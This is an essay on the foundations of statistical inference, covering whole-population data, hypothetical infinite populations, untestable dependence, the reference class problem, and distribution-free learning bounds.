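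Deming also did not think that analytic studies needed more random sampling. A trial of two wheat treatments on a random sample of all the farmland in the world would give an average over every soil and climate without showing where either treatment was better. Deming preferred to choose a few very different climates on purpose. He pointed out that much of what scientists know comes from such *judgment samples*, often in convenient places such as a hospital or Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in England. A randomized comparison there can show, with a calculable probability of error, that two treatments differ under some conditions. Deming counted this as a contribution to knowledge, though an incomplete one, even if the same conditions never occur again.

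### Data on everybody

Researchers now often have records on everyone of interest, such as every case of a certain cancer in a country. The finite population correction then makes the sampling error zero, so it is unclear what a confidence interval would be for.

Alexander (2015), in *What's more general than a whole population?*, compares a cancer registry with an election. If every voter takes part in a presidential election, nobody needs a margin of error for the winner's share, because the count decides the result. Similarly, a complete registry gives the exact percentage of cancer patients who are women. Alexander argues that a researcher who still attaches a confidence interval to that percentage must have some wider group in mind, such as future patients or patients in other countries. The interval is then informative about that group only to the extent that the registry's patients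 resemble it.

Alexander also checked whether researchers say what the wider group is, by searching the medical database PubMed for papers published since 1994 with "whole population" in the title. Of the 64 papers found, 13 presented data on people and gave P values or confidence intervals in their abstracts. Only two of the 13 referred to a wider population: one extended its results from Western Australia to the whole country, and the other from children in north-east Scotland to children across the UK.

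This is evidence that the habit exists, but not of how common it is. Seven of the 13 studies came from Western Australia, and the search missed many papers, including all 11 that Alexander found on a nearly complete Danish leukemia registry.

Sociologists had faced the same problem earlier. In 1995 Richard Berk, Bruce Western and Robert Weiss wrote about "apparent populations", data sets that already contain every case, such as all the countries of a certain type. They recommended Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities directly to the possible values of an unknown quantity and so don't require imagining repeated samples. Alexander answers this kind of proposal by saying that the data already contain everyone, so any remaining uncertainty must concern something wider.

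Even complete records of a group of people don't show what would have happened to them under a different treatment. *Sampling-based vs. Design-based Uncertainty in Regression Analysis* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2017) uses the 50 American states as an example. Suppose a researcher has average earnings for every state and compares the states whose minimum wage is above the federal one with the rest. The difference is a fact about the 50 states, and its standard error is zero. The effect of the higher minimum wage on those same states remains uncertain, because each state has earnings under only one of the two policies. When the data cover everyone, the finite population correction removes the uncertainty about the difference but not the uncertainty about the effect. *Recent Developments in Inference* (2021) gives another example of complete data, a grocery store with a record of every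 purchase.

So Alexander is wrong to infer a wider target from every such interval, at least when the interval is for a causal effect. This is not an objection to Greenland, whose lidocaine P value is about these same missing outcomes. Missing outcomes also justify an interval only when the researcher knows how the treatments came about. Abadie and colleagues' formulas for this example assume random assignment, but states don't raise their minimum wages at random. Applying the formulas to real states needs the same kind of assumption that Greenland says epidemiologists can rarely justify.

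A reader of the textbook *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* once asked how to interpret standard errors when the data cover a whole population. In *Pop Quiz*, the economist Joshua Angrist, signing as JA, offered possible answers that included unobserved counterfactuals, an imagined superpopulation and a random process that generates the data. He admitted that he tries not to think about such things.

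### Statistics as description

Greenland has since extended the argument to randomized studies. Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland (2018), in *Inferential Statistics as Descriptive Statistics*, point out that a P value depends on much more than the randomization, including whether the researchers measured what they meant to measure and whether they picked which results to report after seeing them. Even a loose cable in a measuring device can produce a small P value.

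They conclude that a P value only describes how the data relate to all these assumptions, so it remains correct even if some of them are false. Researchers may still draw conclusions about a larger population, but this inference "must be scientific rather than statistical", and a single study is almost never enough to support it.

This would change how researchers word their results. A 2017 study of antidepressants in pregnancy estimated that the rate of autism was 1.61 times as high among exposed children, with a 95% interval from 0.997 to 2.59. Because the interval just included 1, the researchers wrote that exposure was not associated with autism. Amrhein and colleagues would instead report that ratios from essentially no association to a relatively strong one were compatible with the data, given the model, and they call the range a *compatibility interval*. They also note that the 2017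 researchers presented their result as conflicting with earlier studies, although those studies had found nearly the same ratio, about 1.6.

In the handbook chapter *Statistical methods*, Greenland (2025) argues that statistical inferences apply to slightly more than the people studied. In an invented example, a health insurance organization invites 1,000 randomly chosen members to a survey about cannabis, and 600 supply usable data. These 600 are very unlikely to be a random sample of the members, or even of the 1,000. Ordinary statistical inferences about cannabis use therefore apply only to members who would have supplied usable data if invited, whom Greenland describes as exchangeable with the people in the analysis. Researchers can't say exactly who these members are unless they measured whatever determines who takes part. Similarly, statistics from a randomized trial apply only to people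 who would have qualified for the trial, joined it and stayed in it.

Of the 600, 120 report using cannabis, and 10 of these (8.3%) later receive a serious psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 16 of the other 480 (3.3%). Fisher's exact test gives a P value of 0.041, making the result slightly less surprising than five heads in five tosses of a fair coin. In Greenland's view, this P value applies only to the hypothesis that reported use and diagnosis have no association in this hard-to-identify group. Using it to test whether cannabis affects mental health would require the absurd assumption that someone had randomized people's cannabis use.

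The exchangeable members in the 2025 chapter are much like the parent population that Greenland dismissed as artificial in 1990. That population, in the Framingham example, was a failed attempt to give the P value a meaning, whereas Greenland uses the exchangeable members to show how little the statistics cover.

### Decisions about other people

A common objection to the strict view is that hardly anyone wants a claim about only the people studied. Deming made a version of it against statistics textbooks. In one exercise, testers measure how long 19 chutes from two batches take to burn, and the student has to decide whether "the two populations" are identical. Because the test destroyed the chutes, Deming thought only the process for making new ones could matter. Similarly, in Greenland's lidocaine trial, the 72 hours are over and 100 of the patients are dead by the time the hospital calculates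 the P value, so the result can only help later patients.

Defenders of the strict view agree that later patients are what matters, but they object to presenting a claim about those patients as though the P value had established it. The drawback of their position is that it gives a precise statement about a group whose treatment is over and no probability for the claim that doctors need. Deming relied on experts in the subject to judge that claim and thought that no calculation could replace them.

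*A Pragmatic Framework for Bayesian Utility Magnitude-Based Decisions* (2025) objects to Greenland's position that decisions belong in reviews and commentaries that combine many studies. It accepts that such reviews are better when they exist, but notes that practitioners and policymakers often have to act on a single study, long before a review is written. Amrhein and colleagues say that decision makers should preferably not rely on single studies. They say that "only time can tell" when we can be confident that we know something, because successful theories are the ones that survive decades of scrutiny. A pregnant woman who takes antidepressants, however, has to decide within weeks whether to continue.

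## The view that data are draws from a hypothetical distribution

Researchers who want to say something about people they did not study usually treat their data as draws from a hypothetical population or distribution, and make claims about that population or distribution. The assumption is more than a century old, and the statisticians who introduced it described the population as hypothetical.

### A population of experiments nobody has run

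Student's *The Probable Error of a Mean* (1908) begins by treating any experiment as one member of a "population" of experiments "which might be performed under the same conditions". On this view, someone who tries a fertilizer on ten plots has a sample of ten from all the trials that could be run on such plots, almost none of which will take place.

Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) made this view the basis of statistics. For Fisher, the purpose of statistical methods was to replace a mass of data with a few numbers that contain all the relevant information. To do this, the statistician constructs a "hypothetical infinite population", treats the data as a random sample from it, and describes that population with a few parameters. A bell curve has only two, its mean and its standard deviation, so the statistician can discard anything in the data that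 doesn't help to estimate them.

Fisher explained the idea with a die. To say that the probability of a five is one-sixth means that fives would make up one-sixth of an infinite number of throws with the die in its original condition. It doesn't mean that exactly one million of the next six million throws will be fives. A real die would wear out, but Fisher thought this didn't make the statement false, because it doesn't describe any real series of throws.

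Fisher even held that there is "no falsehood" in treating any set of independent measurements as a random sample from an infinite population, made up of all the numbers that the same "matrix of causal conditions" would produce. The remaining question is "Of what population is this a random sample?", which Fisher thought every practical statistician must often ask. He left the choice of the population's mathematical form to the statistician, who could test it against the data afterwards. Three years later, in *Theory of statistical estimation* (Fisher, 1925), he conceded that the idea of an infinite hypothetical population needed a more precise logical specification than the phrase supplies.

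Many economists doubted that probability theory applied to economic data such as yearly prices, because each year's price depends on the one before. In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944), the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo replied that the observations need not be independent or have the same distribution. Economists can treat the whole set, say 30 years of prices, as a single draw from a joint distribution for all 30 years, and that distribution may be purely hypothetical. This extended the approach to almost any data, but it made the assumption harder to check, because economists observe only one draw.

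Statisticians still disagree about what Fisher's population is. David Spiegelhalter has described it as more of a thought experiment than an objective reality. Vos (2025) replies in *Random Variables aren't Random* that it is a mathematical object, a smooth approximation to the distribution of values in a real finite population, and that using it doesn't require imagining endless repeated samples. This defends the calculation well for a survey that sampled at random. But Vos also says that a physical randomization has to connect the mathematics to the population, so the defense does not cover a study like Framingham.

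### Questions about processes

The best argument for a hypothetical distribution is that scientists mostly ask about processes, as in Deming's analytic studies. In *From evidence to understanding*, a commentary on Fisher's 1922 paper, Hand (2015) notes that statistics began by summarizing the population and economy of the state, and expanded during the twentieth century to questions about underlying mechanisms, the future and the likely results of actions.

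Gregor Mendel, for example, counted 7,324 seeds from hybrid pea plants and found that 1,850 of them, or 25.3%, were wrinkled. According to his theory of inheritance, each such seed has a one in four chance of being wrinkled. One would therefore expect 1,831 wrinkled seeds, give or take about 37, and Mendel had 19 more than that. The count agrees well with "one in four" as a statement about the process that produces seeds, although the share among these particular seeds was not exactly one in four. The comparison is informative even though nobody sampled the seeds from a larger collection, and it does not require believing that an infinite population of seeds exists.

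Spanos (2021) mentions in *Statistical modeling and inference in the era of Data Science* that Mendelian inheritance was Neyman's favorite example of a model that explains how observations arise. Neyman is better known in this debate for the design-based method, so at least one of the founders saw the two approaches as compatible.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues that nearly every analysis generalizes, whether or not the analyst admits it. In the comments on a blog post, *The Anti-Bayesian Moment and Its Passing*, he lists three kinds of generalization: from a sample to a population, from a treatment group to a control group, and from measurements to what the researcher wanted to measure. People do calculations on data to learn about what Gelman calls "non-data entries", such as people outside the sample or the level of arsenic in a well. This requires assumptions, except in rare cases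 such as perfectly clean random sampling. Greenland replied in the same thread that perfectly clean random sampling is itself an assumption that researchers rarely satisfy.

Another commenter suggested that ordinary regression needs hardly any assumptions, since in large samples it estimates an average slope in the distribution behind the data, whatever its shape. Gelman answered that the existence of such a distribution is already a huge assumption, because it implies that the process is stable, that the sample represents the population and that the measurements bear on the question. He uses data-generating processes all the time, but objects to calling them a minimal assumption.

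Assuming a distribution at least gives researchers something definite to criticize. Hennig (2020), in *Frequentism-as-model*, points out that a model has to specify how observing one case can inform us about another. The i.i.d. assumption does this by treating the differences between cases as irrelevant. Hennig thinks statisticians have to ignore some differences to learn anything from more than one case, not that the cases really are identical.

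### Testing the assumptions

Fisher thought that a "rigorous and objective test" of fit would remove the dangers of choosing a population. Spanos has developed this idea into a two-stage procedure, in which researchers test the model's probability assumptions, such as independence, and revise the model until it passes before using it to answer their research question. He warns that without these checks, a test with a nominal error rate of 5% can have an actual rate closer to 90%.

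Spanos illustrates this with a textbook example, a regression of Intel's monthly share returns on those of the American stock market, using 64 observations from 2000 to 2005. The slope is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.24, so Intel's shares tended to rise or fall by about 2% when the market moved by 1%. The constant is close to zero, as a standard theory of share prices predicts, so the theory appears to have passed the test.

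But those standard errors are correct only if the errors in different months are independent and the relationship stays the same throughout. If so, nothing should predict the residuals, the part of each month's return that the regression line does not account for. Spanos tested this with a second regression. A high residual in one month tended to be followed by a lower one in the next (a coefficient of −0.28, with a standard error of 0.11). The residuals also followed a curved trend over the five years, and the second month was an outlier. Spanos concludes that inferences from the original regression are unreliable.

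The Intel test worked because months come in order. Without an order, a location or a known grouping, a researcher has little basis for testing independence. Hennig's example is a series that alternates between 50 zeros and 50 ones. Tosses of a fair coin are exactly as likely to produce this series as any irregular one of the same length. It counts against independence only because the researcher decides that long runs matter, perhaps because they would mislead the later analysis.

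Testing a model's assumptions before using it also has a side effect, which Hennig calls the misspecification paradox. A researcher who uses the i.i.d. model only when there are no long runs will never apply it to data with long runs, although they should sometimes occur under the model. The data that pass the test therefore don't quite follow the model. Hennig thinks this does little harm if the model was adequate before the test. If it was not, selecting the data sets that pass often doesn't improve the analysis, and sometimes makes it worse.

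Studies of the performance of such two-stage procedures have had mixed results, and surprisingly many of the researchers advise against testing first. Shamsudheen and Hennig found a more favorable case, in which some data sets fit the model and others come from a troublesome distribution. For some mixtures of the two, testing first and choosing a method accordingly detects real effects more often than using either method every time.

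### A shift that no test can find

Some failures of independence leave no trace at all. Suppose a laboratory takes 10,000 readings of a quantity whose true value is μ. The readings scatter with a variance of 1. The instrument is also slightly off that day, by an amount Z that is the same for every reading. Over many days Z would average zero and have a variance of 0.01, so it is typically about 0.1 in one direction or the other. Each reading is then

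reading = μ + Z + individual error

An analyst who assumes that the readings are i.i.d. around μ divides their standard deviation, 1, by the square root of 10,000 and reports a standard error of 0.01. But averaging reduces only the individual errors. The variance of the average is

0.01 + 1/10,000 = 0.0101

and its square root, the true standard error, is about 0.1. The analyst's 95% interval extends only 0.02 either way, so it would contain μ about 15% of the time. A test at the 5% level would reject the true value about 85% of the time, close to the extreme that Spanos warns about. The 10,000 readings are worth about 99 independent ones. Taking a million readings on the same day would reduce the computed standard error to 0.001 and leave the true one at 0.1.

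The data look i.i.d. because the shift Z is the same in every reading. Subtracting the average from each reading cancels Z, so the scatter of the readings, their order and the shape of their distribution are the same as they would be without it. Z changes only the average, which estimates μ + Z, and the analyst has no way to separate μ from Z.

The correlation between any two of these readings is just under 0.01. Hennig (2021) proves in *Parameters not empirically identifiable or distinguishable, including correlation between Gaussian observations* that if the errors follow a bell curve, no method can estimate a correlation of this kind, however many readings there are. The data don't even provide evidence for one value over another, including zero.

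A newer test, proposed in *A General Test for Independent and Identically Distributed Hypothesis* (2025), has the same limit. It compares means of the same data under different weightings, which should be nearly equal if the data are i.i.d. This can reveal an abrupt change partway through a series, but not a shift common to all the readings, because such a shift moves every weighted mean by the same amount.

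The laboratory could find the problem by taking readings on other days. The averages from two days would typically differ by about 0.14, ten times as much as the i.i.d. assumption implies. Taking more readings on the same day would not help, so someone has to suspect the instrument before the laboratory will think to use other days.

Studies of people can have shared shifts too. Hennig imagines a test of whether a sales seminar raises the turnover of the salespeople who attend it. If they all attend together, they may learn from talking to one another even if the instructor is useless, and the resulting rise in turnover would look like evidence that the instructor is good. Hennig concludes that data can reveal dependence only if the dependence follows a known order or variable, or makes particular patterns more or less common. He adds that the researcher has to specify in advance what to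 look for.

Fisher was therefore too optimistic about tests of fit. They are still worth running, because a failure like Intel's is informative, but a pass excludes only the departures that the test was able to detect. Researchers have to judge other departures from what they know about how the data were produced.

### Which population?

The standard error of 0.01 is correct if the population consists of all the readings that the instrument would have given that day, because the average of the 10,000 readings then estimates μ + Z. If the population covers all the days on which someone might use the instrument, the standard error is 0.1. Because the readings are exchangeable, de Finetti's theorem allows the analyst to treat them as i.i.d. draws from some distribution, but it doesn't determine which of these populations the analyst should care about.

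Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*, and the logician John Venn described a version of it in 1866. Any case belongs to many classes, and an event can have a different frequency in each. A 60-year-old smoker in Boston belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, smokers and Bostonians, which all have different rates of heart attack. No fact about the smoker determines which of these rates is the real probability that he or she will have one.

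Fisher's definition does not solve the problem, because someone still has to decide which causal conditions must stay the same. Student's "same conditions" require the same decision. If the conditions include everything that happened on the day of the study, every repetition produces the same data. If they include less, the imagined repetitions vary more and the uncertainty grows.

Hennig shows how much can depend on the choice with a 2005 analysis by Shang and colleagues in *The Lancet*. They combined eight trials of homeopathy against placebo and treated the trials' effects as draws from one distribution. The trials included several thousand patients, but the sample of trials was only eight. Many homeopaths consider classical homeopathy, in which the practitioner chooses a remedy for each individual, the only proper kind. Only two of the trials used it, so anyone interested in a population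 of such trials has a sample of two.

Shang and colleagues found no evidence that homeopathy works better than placebo, and the journal's editorial said that the time for further investment in such research had passed. Hennig objects that the confidence interval was very wide, as expected with eight trials, so the same statistics could equally support a call for more trials. Chemistry may give people good reasons to expect that homeopathy does nothing, and those reasons would justify putting all eight trials in one class. But then the conclusion would depend largely on the chemistry, and the analysis would not persuade a supporter of classical homeopathy.

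The same question comes up in Bayesian statistics, where an analyst begins with a *prior distribution*, the probabilities assigned to the possible values of an unknown quantity before seeing the data. In a blog post about Hennig's paper, Gelman (2020) suggested that there is a true prior, the distribution of that quantity over all the problems to which people will fit the model. Commenters asked what this would mean for a test of lead in drinking water, where the class of problems might be thousands of water suppliers, one supplier over many years, or industrial processes and mines as well. Gelman agreed that an analyst working on one problem should not base the prior on every other use of the method, but still found the idea helpful for understanding how a method performs in general.

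One reply is that every approach requires choosing a population. Someone generalizing to a finite population also has to say which one, and that choice can't be determined from the data either. Researchers who state the process they have in mind, and the differences they are ignoring, give critics something to dispute. This reply defends careful researchers well, but many papers report a standard error without describing any process, and the software prints the same number whichever process the researchers had in mind.

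In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, Miller (2024) asks researchers to imagine that the questions in a test of a language model come from an infinite, unseen superpopulation of questions. The test score then estimates an underlying skill, with a standard error. Because questions often come in groups, such as several about one passage of text, Miller also adjusts for grouping, which raised the standard error on one reading test from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

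That correction is possible because the analyst knows which questions belong together. Miller's formulas cannot correct for a feature that all the questions share, such as one team's habits in writing them. Such a feature would shift the whole score, as the faulty instrument shifted every reading. The superpopulation is also hard to describe, since nobody drew the questions from it and it is unclear which other questions it contains.

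### Useful fictions

Hennig's *frequentism-as-model* is one answer to how an imaginary population can support a claim of fact. Researchers temporarily think of a situation as if a random process had generated it, work out what would follow, and compare this with what they observe. They do not assume that the model is true. Hennig denies that such models can be even approximately true, because nobody can define the distance between a probability distribution and the world. Gelman disagrees, at least about priors, and holds that a true prior exists although we will never know it.

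A false assumption may not matter if correcting it would leave the conclusion unchanged. Hennig calls two models *interpretationally equivalent* if a researcher would draw the same practical conclusion whichever of them were true. Suppose a researcher measures patients' blood pressure before and after a treatment. If the changes are spread symmetrically around zero, whether or not in a bell curve, the researcher will conclude that the treatment does nothing overall. The usual test, the one-sample t-test, assumes a bell curve, but Hennig reports that it is very hard to raise its error rate from 5% to above 7% by changing the distribution's shape.

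That reassurance has limits, because the rare $100 million medical bills in Bahadur and Savage's argument also change only the shape of the distribution, yet they could mislead a t-test almost every time. People who know the subject can often judge such extreme cases implausible. Hennig considers dependence between observations much more dangerous, since it easily inflates the error rate and is hard to rule out.

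The statistician Laurie Davies, whom Hennig quotes, believes in a true amount of copper in a water sample but not in a true parameter value. A chemist's factual claim is about the copper. A model that treats the readings as random draws can help to estimate the amount if the mean of the draws corresponds to it, which the chemist can check by running the instrument on samples with a known copper content. Neyman wrote that applying any mathematical theory requires "a solid bridge over an abyss". Building that bridge takes an explanation of how the model corresponds to actual events, then an empirical check that it does.

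Mendel's theory has passed such checks, because breeders have repeated the crosses many times and biologists know how chromosomes separate. Framingham's investigators could not check their hypothetical population in the same way, because they could not repeat 1948 with other residents. Whether such a fiction is useful therefore depends on evidence from outside the calculation, such as successful predictions about new data.

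Hennig largely accepts this. Hennig thinks that no single analysis can establish a scientific claim and that confidence should come from many attempts to investigate the same hypothesis in different ways. Hennig defends significance tests and confidence intervals against calls to abandon them, but reads them as statements about which models are compatible with the data. A model's compatibility with the data is not evidence against other models. Amrhein, Trafimow and Greenland recommend almost the same wording, although they start from the view that the statistics only describe the data.

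## The view that no true data-generating distribution exists

Hennig keeps the hypothetical distribution as a way of thinking about data, without believing in it. Höltgen and Williamson would rather do without it when the data are about people. They first argued this in the 2024 paper *Which distribution were you sampled from?* and published a revised version in 2026 at a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They write mainly for machine learning researchers, who often describe training a model as learning the distribution behind the data, but the argument applies equally to an epidemiologist who treats patients as draws from a distribution.

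### Probability as a construction

The best-known denial of objective probability comes from de Finetti, who proved the theorem on exchangeability. In the preface to the 1974 edition of *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist* reprints in part, he wrote in capital letters that "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST". He classed belief in objective probability with belief in the cosmic ether, fairies and witches.

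For de Finetti, a probability expresses how uncertain someone is, whatever the uncertainty is about. The 2,001st to 3,000th decimal digits of π, for instance, are fixed, but someone who hasn't looked them up can reasonably give each possible digit a probability of one in ten.

Costa (2026), in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said “PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST”*, explains that de Finetti rejected only the idea that things have probabilities in the way they have masses or temperatures. Readers often take the slogan as a rejection of probability altogether, but de Finetti thought rational people must follow the rules of probability, because otherwise their beliefs would contradict one another.

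Höltgen and Williamson also hold that people construct probabilities rather than discover them. They answer the objection that quantum mechanics seems to give events real probabilities by pointing out that some versions of it are deterministic. Even if the world does contain real chances, the chance that a particular coin lands heads would depend on tiny details of the toss that nobody can measure, so it could not be the probability that statisticians use.

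Games of chance seem to be a better case for real probabilities. On an American roulette wheel, each number comes up about once in 38 spins, and knowing the last thousand results doesn't help anyone predict the next. Höltgen and Williamson follow the philosopher Michael Strevens in thinking that this stability makes the probability look like a physical property of the wheel. But the probability depends on what the gambler knows. The mathematicians Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built devices that helped them beat casinos at roulette.

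### Which people, and which years?

One could define the true distribution more concretely, as the complete records of an actual population, but it may then depend on the period the records cover. Höltgen and Williamson consider predicting whether a person in the UK with certain characteristics will commit a crime within a year. The true probability would be the share who do so among all people with those characteristics in the country over some period. The period could be 10 years or 20, and if few people have those characteristics, the two shares may be quite different.

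Detailed records make small groups unavoidable. Ten yes-or-no characteristics give 1,024 possible descriptions of a person, and 30 give more than a billion, so most descriptions fit nobody and many of the others fit only one or two people.

Suppose a lender's records cover millions of people, but only three have a certain very high income and certain other favorable characteristics, and two of those three happened to default. The true probability of default for this description would be two-thirds, and one more such borrower would change it to one-half or three-quarters. Höltgen and Williamson say that a lender could not learn such an unstable number and should not want to, since it would be foolish to refuse loans to people with excellent finances because of two defaults. The lender wants a general pattern, such as the tendency of people with higher incomes to default less.

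A believer in true distributions can reply that the real probability is low, perhaps 2%, and that three borrowers are too few to reveal it. But to arrive at 2%, someone has to decide which other borrowers are similar to these three. This is the reference class problem again, and Höltgen and Williamson regard the decision as the model builder's choice.

They also tested how much the choice of period matters, using records for the four most populous states from the American Community Survey, a large government survey. They trained four kinds of model to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from characteristics such as age and education. One was logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The other three were versions of gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. The simplest version used 100 shallow trees and the most detailed used 500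 deeper ones. They trained each model twice, once on half of the 2017 records and once on that same half plus records from 2014 to 2016.

They then compared the two models' predictions for people in the 2018 survey. The models were almost equally accurate, but about 10% of the predictions differed by at least 10%. This is possible because accuracy is an average, so it stays the same if a change of model corrects the predictions for some people and makes them wrong for as many others.

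The choice of period doesn't explain all of these differences. The second model in each pair also had about four times as much data, which would have changed some predictions even if the economy had stayed the same. Höltgen and Williamson themselves cite research on loans, rearrests and medical diagnoses in which equally good models of the same type, trained for the same task, often differed by 20 to 40 percentage points in their predictions for individuals. Someone who believes in true probabilities would say that each person has one, and that all these models estimate it imperfectly. The experiment shows that the choice of period matters to the people concerned, but it doesn't show that true probabilities don't exist.

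In a further experiment, models trained on 2014 data did worse in each later year, which is better evidence that the population itself was changing. One likely reason for the decline is that wages rose while the $50,000 threshold stayed the same.

### Quetelet's average man

Höltgen and Williamson compare the belief in true distributions with a nineteenth-century idea. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet studied French criminal court records from 1826 to 1831 and found that the same crimes recurred every year with almost the same frequency. He described prisons, galleys and scaffolds as an account "paid with a terrifying regularity" (quoted in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*).

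To explain such regularities, Quetelet invented the "average man", who had the average value of every human attribute in his country and represented its society as the center of gravity represents a physical body. Höltgen and Williamson think that a true conditional distribution differs from the average man mainly in its level of detail, because it describes an abstract person for each combination of characteristics instead of one for each nation. Quetelet and the modern researcher both infer from the stability of the records that something abstract must be producing them.

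Another explanation uses only counting. Suppose a country makes 10,000 loans over two years and 1,000 of them end in default. In more than 99.9% of the ways to divide the loans into two halves of 5,000, the default rates of the halves are within two percentage points of each other. This follows from arithmetic on a fixed collection of loans, without assuming an average borrower or a law of default.

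### An urn of past and future cases

Höltgen and Williamson use the same kind of counting to explain how a model can learn from data. They imagine an urn with one ball for each actual case, past or future. The past cases are the balls already drawn, and the future cases are the ones still inside. Drawn balls are not put back, because each case, such as a loan made last year, happens only once.

A lender wants to know the default rate and also to predict which borrowers will default. Typically the lender tries many prediction rules on past loans and keeps the one with the fewest errors. That rule may have done well partly by luck, so a guarantee for one rule chosen in advance is not enough. Höltgen and Williamson therefore adapted a theorem by Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, that covers every rule in a set at once.

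The guarantee depends on how flexible the set of rules is, measured by the set's *VC dimension*, *h*. This is the largest number of cases for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no predictions. For example, if each rule multiplies nine characteristics by weights, adds the results and predicts a default when the total exceeds some cutoff, the set of all such rules has a VC dimension of 10.

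The theorem limits the share of splits that go badly, meaning those in which at least one rule's error rate on the remaining cases differs from its error rate on the *l* training cases by more than ε. The proof has three steps:

- The share of bad splits is less than twice the share in which some rule's error rates differ by more than ε/2 between the training cases and a second set of *l* cases from the urn.
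- On these 2*l* cases, the rules can produce fewer than 1.5 × (2*l*)<sup>*h*</sup>/*h*! different patterns of errors.
- For any one pattern, the share of splits with a difference that large is less than 3 × exp(−ε²*l*/4).

Multiplying the three limits together gives

share of bad splits < 9 × (2*l*)<sup>*h*</sup>/*h*! × exp(−ε²*l*/4)

The urn must also still contain at least as many cases as the training set. With *h* = 10 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives these limits:

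| Training cases | Limit on the share of bad splits |
|---|---|
| 39,000 | 9.4 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 |
| 45,000 | about 1 in 83,000 |
| 50,000 | about 1 in 8 billion |

A share can't exceed 1, so the limit for 39,000 cases rules out nothing, and the limit for 40,000 rules out almost nothing. With 50,000 cases, a randomly chosen split is almost certain to go well. The change is abrupt because going from 40,000 to 50,000 cases multiplies the middle factor by about nine but divides the last factor by 72 billion.

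The formula is also very conservative because it must hold for any urn and every rule in the set. For a single rule fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality requires only about 740 training cases to keep the share of bad splits below 5%.

Vapnik's original theorem compares the training error rate with the error rate under a hypothetical distribution, and its formula has the same right-hand side as the urn version's. The urn version turns into Vapnik's as the number of remaining cases grows without limit. Höltgen and Williamson conclude that researchers don't need a distribution to understand how learning can succeed. They are right about the mathematics, since the urn version counts splits and doesn't use probability.

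### Is the actual split a typical one?

The theorem describes all the possible ways to split the urn, but only one split actually happens. Suppose a lender trains a rule on 50,000 loans from good years, and it makes errors on 2% of them. A recession follows, and the rule makes errors on 15% of the next 50,000 loans. The theorem is still true, because fewer than one in 8 billion of the ways to split these 100,000 loans are that bad, but the recession has produced one of those splits.

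To get from "most splits go well" to "this one probably will", the lender has to treat the actual split as typical. Höltgen and Williamson write that the share of splits could be read as a probability if every split were given the same probability. They call this "an additional assumption" and accept that no guarantee about the future is possible without assumptions. Giving every split the same probability amounts to judging the cases exchangeable. They criticize conformal prediction for relying on exchangeability, so they can hardly consider it harmless here.

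Their income data are also evidence against it. If the cases from different years were effectively randomly mixed, models trained on 2014 data would not have performed steadily worse on later years' data.

Quetelet's crime rates raise the same problem. Counting shows that most ways of dividing the crimes into two groups produce similar rates, but Quetelet observed similar rates in consecutive years. Courts don't sort crimes into years at random, so something else must have kept the years alike. Quetelet thought effects stay the same as long as their causes do. He also expected reform to change the causes, since he urged society in *Recherches sur le penchant au crime aux différens ages* (1831) to reduce the toll of prisons and scaffolds.

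Philosophers have argued about this step since 1947, when Donald Williams proposed a solution to Hume's problem that David Stove later developed. Williams argued that most large samples of a population closely match it, and that the cases observed so far are a large sample, so they probably match the population. Critics objected that this conclusion follows only if every possible sample was equally likely to be observed.

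Campbell and Franklin (2004), in *Randomness and the Justification of Induction*, defend Williams. Suppose a barrel holds 100 balls, 99 of them red, and someone decides to take out ball number 85. The choice is not random, but a person who knows nothing special about that ball should still be 99% confident that it is red. In their view, a sample need not be shown to be random either, as long as nobody has a reason to think it untypical.

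A harder objection concerns samples drawn entirely from one part of a population. Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the Rationality of Induction*, argues that however large such a sample is, no conclusion from it about the rest of the population is safe. Past cases are always such a sample, because none come from the future. Campbell and Franklin reply that logic alone gives no reason to distrust these samples and that experience gives little, since people have found that snow is white and fire burns wherever and whenever they looked.

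They make an exception, mainly for animals and people. Swans are white in some places and black in others, and neighboring suburbs vote differently. That exception covers nearly all the data Höltgen and Williamson write about. Even if ignorance could justify treating a split as typical, a lender could not use that justification, because lenders know that recessions happen.

Henderson reports a further objection, from the philosopher Ian Hacking, that a method may usually be right without its conclusion being credible on each occasion. The theorem concerns how often the training cases resemble the rest, but a lender needs to know whether the particular training cases it has do.

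### Assumptions about real cases

Höltgen and Williamson therefore do without a hidden distribution, but they still need an assumption to infer from observed cases to unobserved ones. The lender now assumes that the split between past and future loans is like most ways of splitting them, rather than that both come from the same distribution.

Something similar happens in Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*. They object that the i.i.d. assumption "cannot be verified even in principle", and derive guarantees with no probabilities and no counting of splits. Their guarantees have the form

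error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity between the two

For one class of rules that fit the old data exactly, the dissimilarity is the product of two quantities. The first depends on how much freedom the old data leave in the predictions for the new cases, and anyone can calculate it from the new cases' characteristics. The second is the extra complexity a rule needs to fit the new outcomes as well, which nobody can calculate until those outcomes are known. Putting a number on the dissimilarity before then requires assuming that this extra complexity is small. Raginsky and Recht state that claims about new data require such assumptions.

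Defenders can reply that the restated assumption is still an improvement because it concerns real cases. A lender can eventually calculate a rule's error rate on next year's loans, but nobody will ever observe its error rate under a hypothetical distribution. Höltgen and Williamson want researchers to make "empirically testable modelling assumptions" about the people a model learns from and the people it will be used on.

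A formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, which they recommend, shows what such an assumption can look like. For a population of *N* people, of whom a study has observed *n*,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population and ρ is the correlation between having the outcome and being in the sample. The formula is exact and contains no probabilities. In the survey of 5,000 of a million adults, suppose that 30% of the region has high blood pressure and that people who have it were slightly more likely to turn up, so that ρ is 0.01. The survey's figure is then about 6.5 points too high. In a random sample, ρ would typically be about 0.001 in either direction, which gives the familiar error of 0.65 points.

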